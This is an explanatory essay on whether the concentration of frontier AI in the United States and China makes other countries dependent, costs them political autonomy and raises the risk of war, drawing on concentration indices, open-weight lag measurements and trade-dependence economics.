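# Whether the concentration of AI capability threatens national autonomy and peace between states

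## The question and the argument in six steps

Firms in the United States and China make the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People and governments nearly everywhere else use those systems on terms that a foreign firm, or the government that regulates it, can change. In 2026 several writers on AI policy argued that this arrangement will leave most countries far behind the leaders and with little say over their own affairs. In a longer version of the argument, a country that does not control the AI doing its productive work becomes dependent, loses political autonomy (the ability to choose its laws, alliances and policies without another state's permission), grows unstable, and becomes more likely to end up in a war.

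Some of the argument's six steps concern computing costs, others concern bargaining, voters or armies, and a reader can accept several while rejecting the rest.

### Frontier AI and how countries use it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, draft a contract and summarise a patient's file, whereas most earlier AI systems did one job each. Last year's frontier model is an ordinary product today, though it works as well as before. The leading American developers are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes as the largest engines of AI innovation. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are some months behind.

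Productive AI is AI that does economically valuable work in a country's firms and public services, whoever owns it. A model that checks insurance claims in Lisbon is part of Portugal's productive AI even if it runs in Virginia. Some of this work doesn't need a frontier model. A two-year-old model may be good enough to book hospital appointments, for example, and much of the disagreement over the argument is about how much work older models can do.

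A producer state hosts frontier developers and can regulate them. In 2026 only the United States and China qualify. A dependent state relies on frontier AI produced under another state's jurisdiction. Reliance comes in degrees, and researchers at the British institute Chatham House point out that even the United States and China are not self-sufficient in AI, because the supply chains cross too many borders. Most writing on the subject is about "middle powers" such as France, Japan or India, which cannot match the producers but hope to influence what happens, and much less is about poorer countries.

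A country can use a foreign model in three ways, and each leaves the supplier with different powers. Most users pay for a remote service that runs the model in a data centre abroad. Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) observe in *The AI Divide* that nobody can stockpile this kind of AI. By contrast, a government that expects an oil embargo can store oil beforehand. The supplier of a remote service can cut off a single customer or a whole country, or take milder steps such as raising the price or reserving the newest model for domestic buyers.

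The country can instead host the foreign model in a data centre on its own soil, as projects in the European Union (EU), South Korea and the United Kingdom aim to do. This gives it more control over the system and the data. Winter-Levy and Leicht think the country would still depend on foreign suppliers, though a cutoff would take effect more slowly. The model needs the developer's updates to stay competitive, and the chips eventually need replacing and come from supply chains under American control. If a supplier withholds both, the model keeps working but becomes outdated.

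An open-weight model gives its user the most control. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone with enough computing power can download them, run the model and alter it. *Sovereignty by Download*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, gives the example of AfriqueQwen-14B, which researchers at the Montreal group McGill-NLP made by further training a model from the Chinese Qwen family on 20 African languages. Nobody can recall weights that are already public, as Frederike Kaltheuner notes in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*. But the developer can decline to publish the next model, and the user still needs a supply of chips.

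### The six premises

The full argument needs all of the following.

1. Few states will hold the most capable AI, and the gap between them and the rest will last.
2. This AI will do so much productive work that a country without control over it could not replace it cheaply.
3. The supplier, meaning the foreign firm or the government above it, can use that dependence to coerce, by threatening to cut off, ration or reprice the service.
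4. Even if the supplier never uses this power, it narrows the country's political choices. Ministers drop a law or avoid an alliance because they expect a penalty that nobody has yet threatened. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes the result as formal sovereignty that looks intact while practical control weakens.
5. Dependence destabilises the country from within, through lost jobs, lost tax revenue and lost trust in government.
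6. Dependence, together with unequal growth in power, makes war more likely.

The second premise is about the future. In February 2026 Winter-Levy and Leicht judged that a cut-off would do limited harm for now, since few hospitals, power grids or armed forces needed frontier AI to function. They expected a cut-off to do more harm as the technology spread.

The first three premises depend on one another, because a supplier's threat is weak if the customer can buy elsewhere or do without. Premise 4 adds only that governments anticipate the threat and adjust to it. Premises 5 and 6 concern how voters, treasuries and armies behave, which no fact about the supply of AI can settle. If, for illustration, each step were 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the probability that the first four all hold would be about 41 per cent, and the probability that all six hold would be about 26 per cent.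 Someone who finds every step plausible could therefore still reasonably doubt that all six are true.

### Leicht's permanent periphery

The best-known version of the early steps is *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, a 2026 essay by Anton Leicht, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The title plays on a fear common in San Francisco that AI will freeze the class structure and leave many people in a "permanent underclass". Leicht thinks foreigners have more to fear than Americans. Americans elect the government that regulates the developers and can tax their profits and share them out. A bookkeeper in Milan who loses work to one of the developers' models can't vote for that government and has no claim on the tax revenue.

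Leicht assumes three things without arguing for them. The first is that AI progress will continue and perhaps accelerate. The second is that American frontier developers will reap most of the gains. The third is that AI will come to dominate both the economy and relations between states, so that power goes to whoever deploys the best systems.

On those assumptions, the argument is mostly about access. Developers and American officials have three reasons to ration it: rivals can train cheaper models on a frontier model's answers (distillation), criminals can misuse the model, and computing capacity may run short. All three are reasons to favour trusted and domestic customers. Leicht's evidence comes from 2026. Anthropic's first list of users for Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, included no foreign firm or government, and in June US export controls led the company to withdraw its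 newest models temporarily.

Leicht concedes to Reed (2026) that, for now, a lag of a few months often would not matter. If a new product takes 24 months to leave the factory, learning a few months early which material to use is worth little. The worry is that a lag will matter more as cycles shorten. Three months is an eighth of a 24-month cycle but half of a six-month one, and a firm that always starts the next round of tests first may also get the patents. In cyber defence or financial trading, there may be no fixed standard of "good enough", because success depends on whether the adversary's AI is better.

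The countries left behind fare better than the essay's title suggests. Leicht grants that they keep growing in wealth, leisure and health at about the pace the world has known since the industrial revolution, and that some of the frontier's benefits spill over to them. But they decline relative to the countries at the centre. Their exports, such as Japanese machines and Milanese suits, buy a shrinking share of a growing world economy, and they end up too weak to refuse a stronger state's demands. How bad this is depends heavily on how extraordinary life at the centre becomes, which is the hardest part of the picture to check in advance.

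Leicht's remedy also departs from the six-step argument. He advises middle powers to buy American frontier AI, to offer sites and electricity for American data centres in exchange for access, and to keep hold of things essential to the AI economy, such as chipmaking equipment. He accepts that this entrenches technological dependence, because he sees exclusion as the danger and dependence as necessary to avoid it. Anyone who firmly holds premises 3 and 4 should be uncomfortable with this advice.

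### The Europe 2031 scenario

In June 2026 a group of AI researchers, policy analysts and investors made a similar argument through a story. *Europe 2031*, by Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, follows a fictional European Commission official through real events up to that month and invented ones up to March 2031.

In the story, a wave of ransomware in 2027 does the most damage to European public bodies that have switched to weaker home-grown AI. By 2029 computing capacity is so scarce that Washington rations inference, the running of trained models, by country. Most of Europe falls into a middle tier of about 100 countries, which together may use at most 25 per cent of any American provider's frontier capacity. European customers had been using nearly that much by themselves, so the cap roughly halves what they can use. The EU considers retaliating but lacks the votes. By 2030 better-equipped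 foreign firms are taking European business, and income that European governments used to tax is going to American companies. Welfare costs climb, and populist parties lead the polls in most member states. In 2031 the United States demands control of ASML, the Dutch firm that is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and threatens to end all European access to American AI if refused.

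The story so far covers premises 1 to 5. Premise 6 appears in an unexpected place, because the armed confrontation is between the United States and China over Taiwan and its chip factories, while Europe does not come close to fighting its supplier.

On the Europe 2031 (2026) website, Juijn and colleagues describe the storyline as a plausible future, not a prediction. They also thank Leicht, whose advice "heavily shaped" it, so agreement between the essay and the scenario adds little support to either. Others had reached the idea of a cut-off separately. In *White flag festival*, an earlier scenario from the Dutch institute Clingendael, an American president threatens to end Europe's access to American AI unless Europe gives up Chinese technology.

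Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026) proposes remedies similar to Leicht's. The first on its list is tens of gigawatts of computing capacity on European soil, built partly with American providers. Kaltheuner objects that the story focuses on the harm from ignoring its assumptions and passes over the harm from acting on them if they turn out false. She also objects to the plot turn in which Washington and Beijing both ban open-weight frontier models. Without that ban, Europeans could keep running models close to the frontier on machines of their choosing. This second objection seems right. A story can show that a path to disaster exists, but this one simply assumes that the most obvious way to avoid disaster is unavailable.

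### Replies, and where the chain can break

One reply, aimed at the first two premises, is that AI will become a cheap commodity, because once several models are good enough for most work, buyers choose on price and no supplier has much to withhold. Another is that dependence is mutual. Brookings points out that the American technology industry relies on European, Japanese and South Korean chipmaking equipment, materials and memory. International relations scholars have two older replies to premise 6. Some hold that trade promotes peace because states that profit from each other lose by fighting. Others hold that a dominant power can keep order because it gains from stability and is strong enough to deter those who would disturb it.

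In Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, Juijn argues that if computing power becomes very scarce, American providers will have little incentive to keep serving Europeans. This answers the version of the mutual-dependence reply that rests on Europe's large market, but only while the scarcity lasts. It does not address the equipment that American firms buy from abroad.

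Even if premises 1 to 4 withstand these objections, the last two may not. In an imaginary rich democracy in 2035, American models do a third of the office work, and replacing them would take years. Washington once won a trade concession by threatening to ration access, and ministers now abandon digital taxes before drafting them. All four premises are true of this country, but its politics could still be calm. The same AI may raise output enough for the government to compensate people who lose their jobs, and voters may care more about their pay than about where the models run. Leicht himself allows that a country that closes off its economy and becomes peripheral might be internally stable.

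War does not follow either. A government that cannot do without its supplier has a strong reason to give way in a dispute, and a supplier that gets what it wants by threatening to revoke a licence has little reason to use force. Strong versions of premises 3 and 4 therefore count against premise 6 when the war in question is between those two states.

The later premises could also hold without the earlier ones. Foreign firms with better AI can take a country's export markets and so shrink its tax base even if nobody in the country uses foreign AI, so unrest could occur without dependence. The possible war in Juijn and colleagues' story is between the two producer states, neither of which relies on the other's models. Unequal growth in power might be enough to start such a war. Dependence would be among its causes only if the weakness of third countries could draw the producers into conflict,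 for instance through a struggle over an asset like ASML.

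## How concentrated AI capability is and whether it will stay so

Premise 1 claims that few states hold the most capable AI and that the gap between them and the rest will last. Much of the debate about AI and market power is about firms rather than states. The difference matters because several American developers can compete fiercely while all being subject to the American government's rules. A buyer in Lisbon can shop among them for a better price, but can escape those rules only by turning to a Chinese supplier.

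### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of participants' percentage shares of a market. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred equal sellers score 100. If four firms have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, in this case 3.3. If the firms with 40 and 10 per cent are American and the other two are Chinese, each country has half of the same market, and the index by country is 2,500 + 2,500 = 5,000.

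Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the layers of the AI supply chain on this index, with figures as of July 2026. Where data sources group small participants together, Akimitsu counts them in the market total but does not square their combined share, so each score is a minimum. American competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

| Layer | Largest holders | Index |
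|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, by use | top provider, 19% | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | top three firms, 63% | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | top three firms, 74% | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | top firm, about 57% | 4,174 |
| AI chips | one firm, 86% | not given |
| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | Taiwan, 92% | not given |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |
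| Gallium production | China, 99% | 9,804 |

Concentration in the AI supply chain rises from the finished model towards the raw materials. Akimitsu concludes that the competition debate has focused on the least concentrated layer, the models themselves. The layers upstream include high-bandwidth memory, which is the fast memory beside an AI chip; packaging, which joins the memory to the chip; and the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

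That is true of firms, but the table mixes units. The gallium score counts all of China as one participant, while the model score counts each company separately. When Akimitsu groups frontier models by the developer's country, the index is about 5,500, compared with about 500 when each developer is counted separately. The three largest cloud firms are all American, and counting them as one participant raises the cloud score from 1,410 to at least 3,969. For a dependent state, models and cloud computing are therefore much more concentrated than the table suggests.

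The trend by country is less certain. The index for models rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, but the 2026 value covers only the 23 models released by July. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in the sample and American organisations released 68, for an index of a little over 4,000. Concentration by country has therefore probably increased since 2023, but by less than the 2026 figure suggests. Counting releases also gives a mediocre model as much weight as the best one.

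Companies from outside the two producer states dominate several of the most concentrated layers. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and two of the three memory makers are South Korean. A country trying to become a third producer would have to wait for the same chips as everyone else.

At these layers, the danger is losing the input altogether, because a higher price does little harm. Akimitsu shows that a price rise passes through to the final product in proportion to the input's share of the product's cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost (an invented figure), doubling its price would make the chip 0.1 per cent more expensive. Without gallium, the factory could not make the chip.

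### Computing power, models and people

Computing power is very unevenly spread. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. An older estimate, for May 2025, put the US share at about three-quarters and China's at 15 per cent, but it covered large clusters of chips and used a different dataset, so China's share has not necessarily fallen. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the two countries' combined share of the computing power behind frontier systems at about 90 per cent.

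Ownership is also becoming more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Nvidia designed most of the chips. Its chips provide a little over 60 per cent of total capacity, which includes chips supplied by Google and Amazon, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

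China has no good substitute for Nvidia's chips yet. Epoch AI expects the Chinese firm Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. Smuggled chips may make up about a third of China's total AI computing power.

The distribution of models is much less lopsided. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American frontier firms and dozens of strong Chinese ones. Akimitsu reports that Chinese open-weight models drew about 66 per cent of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose, while American developers drew 33 per cent. Yet Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. These figures can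 both be right because Chinese models are cheap and customers who buy directly from an American developer do not show up on OpenRouter.

The Council on Foreign Relations reports that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented. That attraction may be fading. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an 89 per cent fall since 2017 in the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States, with an 80 per cent fall in 2025 alone. This may not help third countries, since Chinese researchers who decide against moving to the United States may stay in China.

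China has about a seventh of America's computing power, yet its models are only months behind. Computing power may matter less than its price suggests, in which case other countries could catch up too. Or Chinese developers may be making up for the shortage by learning from American models, in which case their progress depends on continued access to those models.

### The frontier premium

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) uses the term "frontier premium" for the gap between the best AI systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives. The gap that matters is in usefulness, which is hard to measure directly, so most researchers measure a time lag instead. They take an open-weight model's test score, find when a closed model first reached that score, and count the time between the two releases.

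In the newest measurement, from 3 December 2026, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. The model-sharing platform Hugging Face puts the lag of the leading open models at two to five months, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

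The US government's testing centre, CAISI, has found longer lags. In spring 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 eight months behind the US frontier, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, performs about as well overall as an OpenAI model from the previous December.

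The choice of test explains much of the disagreement. Kimi K3, an earlier version of the model that Raschka measured, came out in July 2026, when American officials and executives were reassured by estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it immediately beat the best public American models at building the visible parts of websites. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American governments, found it far behind at hacking. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the testers asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choosing, the most serious outcome, whereas the strongest closed models did so on about 20. However, the testers had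 switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get that performance.

The measured lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* analysed 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises a model's scores without making it more useful. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96 on GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, but they scored 42 and 78 on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language. A company's own work is more like the unpublished test, since no developer has trained on it. For demanding work, a lag of six months or more is therefore probably a better guess than three.

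Open-weight models' lag in cyber tasks has been shrinking. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts it at four to seven months for GLM-5.2, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. In October, Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor.

The average gap in the first five months of 2026 was eight points on Epoch AI's capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. By 1 September it was five points, according to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026).

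Mozilla also offers a way to convert the lag in months into a difference in the tasks models can do, using data from METR. METR measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate. This length doubles about every five and a half months for closed models, and open models lag by 4.4 months, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). When the best closed model manages 12-hour tasks, the best open one manages tasks of about seven hours. For shorter jobs, a buyer may not notice the difference.

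If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.8 times as long. The premium can therefore grow while the lag stays constant, which is another form of Leicht's worry about shortening cycles. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *On Kimi K3*. He guesses that the Chinese model was six months behind, and writes that this is fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now".

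Prices are further evidence of the gap in capability. Hugging Face's comparison lists GLM-5.2 at $4.40 per million tokens (word fragments) of output and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at $50. Some customers pay about 11 times as much for Fable 5, the closed model, so it must be substantially better for their work. Others would waste money by choosing it. For example, GLM-5.2 beat Fable 5 in one test of web page design.

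### Why the gap might last

Cost is the simplest reason AI capability is concentrated. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the cost of staying at the frontier grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Over five years it would grow by a factor of 32 to 525, which would exclude most governments as well as most firms.

The upper end of that range would be hard to sustain because chip production limits how fast developers can add computing power. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The top developers' computing power has been able to grow faster than the world's total because most of that total probably went to other users. Once the top developers hold most of it, their growth will have to slow to the pace of chip production. That would make it easier for other developers to catch up, though they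 would have less computing power left to do so.

AI that speeds up AI research could matter more than cost. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that if advanced models can be used to build better ones, middle powers may never catch up. For this to happen, the leader must gain more from its better AI than followers gain from copying and from doing research with their own AI, which might be only four months behind. The leader's advantage would be greater if it kept its best model for internal use, because outsiders could then neither use the model nor train on its answers.

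Copying may also get harder. Ahmed (2026) argues in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese developers up to nine months behind.

### Why it might close

Distillation, in which followers train their models on the leader's answers, has worked well so far, and Mowshowitz thinks it helped Kimi K3. But it works only while the leader keeps selling those answers, and it is unlikely to put a follower ahead by itself.

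Open release spreads capability further, and it can also suit a developer that is short of chips. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, points out that publishing the weights lets other organisations run the model on their own machines. American chip controls may therefore give Chinese firms a reason to publish their weights, and a Chinese firm with plenty of chips might be less willing to do so.

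Running a given level of AI also gets cheaper quickly. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model that does about as well as xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. But efficiency also helps the leading developers, because they can spend the savings on a larger model.

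Forecasts that simply extend the trend have done badly. In June 2026 Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extended a line through past lags on one benchmark and projected that open models would catch up with closed ones around 3 December 2026, while warning that other benchmarks might give different results. On that day Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Extending the trend in Mozilla's figures would risk the same mistake. The task length that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models, and if both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Since late 2025 the measured lag has mostly been between three and ten months, depending on the test, with no clear direction. A lag in that range is the best guess for the next year or two, since either full convergence or a runaway lead would be a break with recent experience.

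### Which futures premise 1 needs

Winter-Levy and his co-authors describe four scenarios that differ in the size of the frontier premium and the speed of progress at the frontier. In the scenario they call Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. More computing power brings dramatic gains, developers stop distillation and protect their methods, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. Chinese models fall far behind, and Washington has the means and the motive to restrict the best systems.

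The other three scenarios are Tiered Access (slow progress and a large premium), Transform or Die (fast progress and a small premium), and Adopt for Advantage (slow progress and a small premium). The article acknowledges that the two variables are linked, because progress that depends on enormous amounts of computing power tends to be fast and to favour whoever has the most chips.

Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, asks instead how interchangeable models become and how much money it takes to build a competitive one. The answers give four markets:

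- **Big AI:** models differ and cost a great deal to build, so only the largest firms can compete.
- **Brent Crude AI:** models are interchangeable, like barrels of oil, but only a few very rich firms can produce them.
- **Specialized Frontiers:** models are cheap to build, and different developers lead in different fields thanks to their own data.
- **Generic AI:** models are cheap and interchangeable, like medicines whose patents have expired.

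Premise 1 in its full form holds only if the frontier premium is large, as it is in Carnegie's Chokepoint World and Tiered Access scenarios and in Big AI, one of Gahntz's four scenarios. Gahntz adds that only Big AI, of those four, would justify the current valuations of frontier developers, so investors are already betting on something like premise 1.

Under Brent Crude AI, few states would produce AI, as the premise requires, but a customer of one producer could switch to another without losing much. That customer's safety would depend on the producers staying rivals, as with oil. Under Specialized Frontiers, a country with strong industrial data could lead in some fields and trail in others, and Gahntz considers this Europe's best scenario. Under Generic AI, the premise is false for models.

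Even then, much of the hardware would come from abroad. Chip and computing suppliers do well in all four of Gahntz's markets, and under Generic AI, Europe still runs its models on foreign cloud infrastructure. The weaker premise that few states control the means to run AI at scale is therefore much more likely to hold than the claim about models.

At the end of 2026, the premium varies by kind of work, so none of these cases fully describes the world. The premium already looks small for web design and other tasks that take a person a few hours, but it is large for hacking and long software projects, where a country's defences may depend on it. Premise 1 is therefore true for some kinds of work and doubtful for others, and its importance depends on which kinds a country cannot do without.

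## What it means for a country to depend on foreign AI

Premise 2 is that a country without control over the AI doing its productive work could not replace it cheaply. The amount of AI a country uses is weak evidence for this. A country that ran half its offices on foreign AI could lose little when the supply stopped if it could buy a similar model elsewhere, while a country that used foreign AI only in its hospitals might lose a great deal.

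### Dependence as the cost of a break

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman pointed out that a country depends on trade exactly as much as it gains from it, because the gain is what it would lose if the trade stopped. Since both sides gain, each can hurt the other by stopping trade. A supplier's power comes from its ability to interrupt trade that the customer cannot replace. If the customer can get the same goods elsewhere at the same price, the supplier has no power over it, however much they trade.

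A country with a big economy doesn't automatically have much of this power. Liu and Yang (2025) tested Hirschman's predictions with modern data. According to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), they found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. They also found that countries adjust their trade to build such power when relations with another country worsen.

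Baldwin's *Interdependence and power* (1980) gives the definition of dependence that fits AI best. A country depends on a relationship to the extent that breaking it would be costly. The cost is an opportunity cost, measured against the best alternative. In Baldwin's example, someone who lives within an easy walk of ten drugstores doesn't depend on any one of them, but someone with a single drugstore within 50 miles does depend on it, even if both buy the same medicines. Baldwin adds that a country can depend on trade without depending on any particular partner. Similarly, a country might be unable to function without AI and still not depend on any one supplier.

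*Power and Interdependence* (1977), by Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, distinguishes two kinds of dependence by whether a country has had time to adapt. Sensitivity is the harm a cut in supply does before the country can adapt, and vulnerability is the harm that remains after it has adapted as well as it can. If a Lisbon insurer loses its AI model overnight and takes two weeks to install another, the claims that pile up in the meantime are part of its sensitivity. If the new model always makes slightly more mistakes than the old one, the harm from those extra mistakes is part of its vulnerability.

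Baldwin disliked these labels and wanted to reserve "dependence" for vulnerability, which is how people ordinarily use the word. The price of caviar in America may move with prices abroad, but nobody calls America dependent on caviar. Baldwin also repeats a warning from the economist Richard Cooper, who used "sensitivity" to mean how strongly trade responds to changes abroad. Trade often responds strongly because buyers can easily switch suppliers, and such buyers would lose little if the trade were cut off. Customers who switch between AI developers whenever prices change are therefore a sign of low vulnerability.

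Keohane and Nye distinguish between sensitivity, the harm a country suffers before it can adjust to a disruption, and vulnerability, the harm that remains after it adjusts. The distinction still seems worth keeping for AI, because a government facing a cut-off may give in during the first week even if the country could have adapted within a year.

A supplier also has to consider what it would lose by cutting off another country. Dependence is asymmetric when a break would hurt one side much more than the other, and only then can the less dependent side carry out a threat to end the relationship with little loss to itself.

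### Cost share and ease of replacement

Economists can put numbers on such a loss with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function, a formula for how output changes when one input runs short. Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2024), in *What if*, used a version of it to estimate what Germany would lose without Russian energy, and judged the loss substantial but manageable. Scaled so that output before the cut equals 1, the formula is:

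Y = [(1 − a) + a·e^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

- Y is output after the cut, as a fraction of output before it.
- a is the share of costs that went on AI before the cut.
- e is the fraction of the AI supply that is still available (an ordinary variable, unrelated to the mathematical constant).
- s is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can use other things, such as labour or older software, in place of AI. If AI becomes 1 per cent dearer relative to other inputs, firms cut their use of it relative to those inputs by about s per cent.

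Suppose AI makes up 5 per cent of costs and half of the AI disappears, so a = 0.05 and e = 0.5. If s = 0.5, the inner exponent is −1, and 0.5 to the power −1 is 2. The bracket is then 0.95 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.05. The outer exponent is also −1, so Y = 1/1.05 = 0.952, and output falls by about 5 per cent. The table gives the fall for other values. These numbers illustrate the formula and are not estimates of any country's loss.

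| AI's share of costs | Easy to replace (s = 2) | Hard (s = 0.5) | Very hard (s = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 1% | 18% |
| 5% | 3% | 5% | 30% |
| 20% | 11% | 17% | 40% |

Heavier use of AI raises an economy's loss, but how hard the AI is to replace can matter more. An economy that spends 1 per cent of its costs on AI that is very hard to replace loses 18 per cent, slightly more than the 17 per cent lost by one that spends 20 per cent of its costs on AI that is merely hard to replace.

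The *Appendix to "What if?"* (Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to judge whether the right-hand column is plausible. It acknowledges that the elasticity is hard to estimate, especially for large cuts, and suggests asking instead what share of all spending would go on the scarce input after the cut, because people have better intuitions about that. In the 5 per cent example with s = 0.1, firms would bid up the price of the remaining AI until it took 96 per cent of all spending. Somebody would find another way to do the work long before that point. With s = 0.5, the share rises only to about 10 per cent, which is believable.

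Bachmann and colleagues expect the elasticity to be low at first, when production processes are rigid, and higher once firms have reorganised. A fall of 30 per cent could therefore describe a country's sensitivity in the first days, and a fall of 3 or 5 per cent could describe its vulnerability a year or two later.

The other way to reduce the loss is to have a fallback, which raises e. If open-weight models could supply 80 per cent of the AI work that the country used to buy, the fall in the example with s = 0.1 would be 3 per cent instead of 30. If the frontier premium is small, a cut-off leaves most of the useful supply in place, and even very rigid firms lose little.

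When e reaches zero, the formula gives an output of zero for any s of 1 or less. That is implausible, because nearly every firm now using AI managed without it a few years ago.

### What makes AI hard to replace

People can go back to working without AI as long as they remember how. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten frequent users in South Korea to go without language models for four working days. The participants put off some tasks, abandoned others and accepted rougher writing. They often misjudged how long a job would take without help, and one had to work overtime. All ten thought that using the models had held back their skills, and one described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug".

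Six of the ten participants were students, and all of them knew they would have the models back on the fifth day, so they had good reason to put things off. In another respect the study may understate the problem, since one student would have refused to take part if a coding assignment had been due that week.

A much larger test came from Italy, which banned ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared Italian software developers with French and Portuguese ones, using data on 88,022 people from the code-sharing site GitHub. Italian developers' productivity, measured by the projects they started and the code they submitted, fell by 6.4 per cent, and their uptake of new programming languages fell by 8.4 per cent. Because the ban applied to everyone in Italy at once, the result is less likely to reflect differences between people who like AI and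 people who don't.

Bonabi and colleagues cite an earlier study of the same ban, by Kreitmeir and Raschky, which compared the four days before it with the four days after. That study found no significant overall change in the amount or quality of work, although developers resolved fewer reported problems. One explanation for the two studies' different results is that people spend the first few days finishing work they had already started, so the loss grows before adaptation reduces it. Most models of supply shocks, by contrast, assume that losses only shrink with time.

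The Italian result on new programming languages doesn't necessarily contradict the Koreans' complaint about lost skills, even though it seems to show that access to ChatGPT helped developers learn. GitHub records can't distinguish developers who have learned a new language properly from those who can write in it only with ChatGPT's help, and only the first group would be any use after a cut-off.

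Losing access to the best model would harm a country less than losing access to all of them. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers professional tasks to do with one of 13 models. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by 8 per cent, so going back to a model a year older would add about 9 per cent (1/0.92 = 1.087). Open-weight models have recently lagged the best models by three to ten months. If Merali's rate still holds and applies to open-weight models, switching to one would add roughly 2 to 7 per cent to the time such tasks take.

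That estimate leaves out the cost of the switch. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, notes that customers adapt their data, workflows, security processes and staff skills to one supplier's products, and must redo much of this work if they leave. Marciniak does not measure how much work this takes. It is probably greatest for agents, AI systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves. An employee can replace the chatbot they use to draft letters in minutes. But an agent that reads invoices, changes the accounts and pays suppliers has passwords, spending limits and a long list of instructions that somebody wrote after it made mistakes. A new model will make different mistakes, so the firm has to test the whole system again before letting it make payments.

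Merali found that better models saved less time on agentic tasks than on plain analysis. This is limited evidence that falling back to worse models would do less harm on agentic tasks, because the experiment covered models available by 2025 and measured time saved by people who were still doing the job. It could not measure what happens when an agent has taken over the job and nobody is left who knows how to do it.

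Figures on how deeply economies use AI are mostly counts of people who use it. Oh and colleagues cite a 2024 Microsoft survey, according to which three-quarters of knowledge workers were already using language models at work. Such a survey counts someone who polishes one email a day with a model the same as someone whose whole department depends on one. For premise 2, it would be more useful to know which tasks would stop if the model became unavailable, and for how long.

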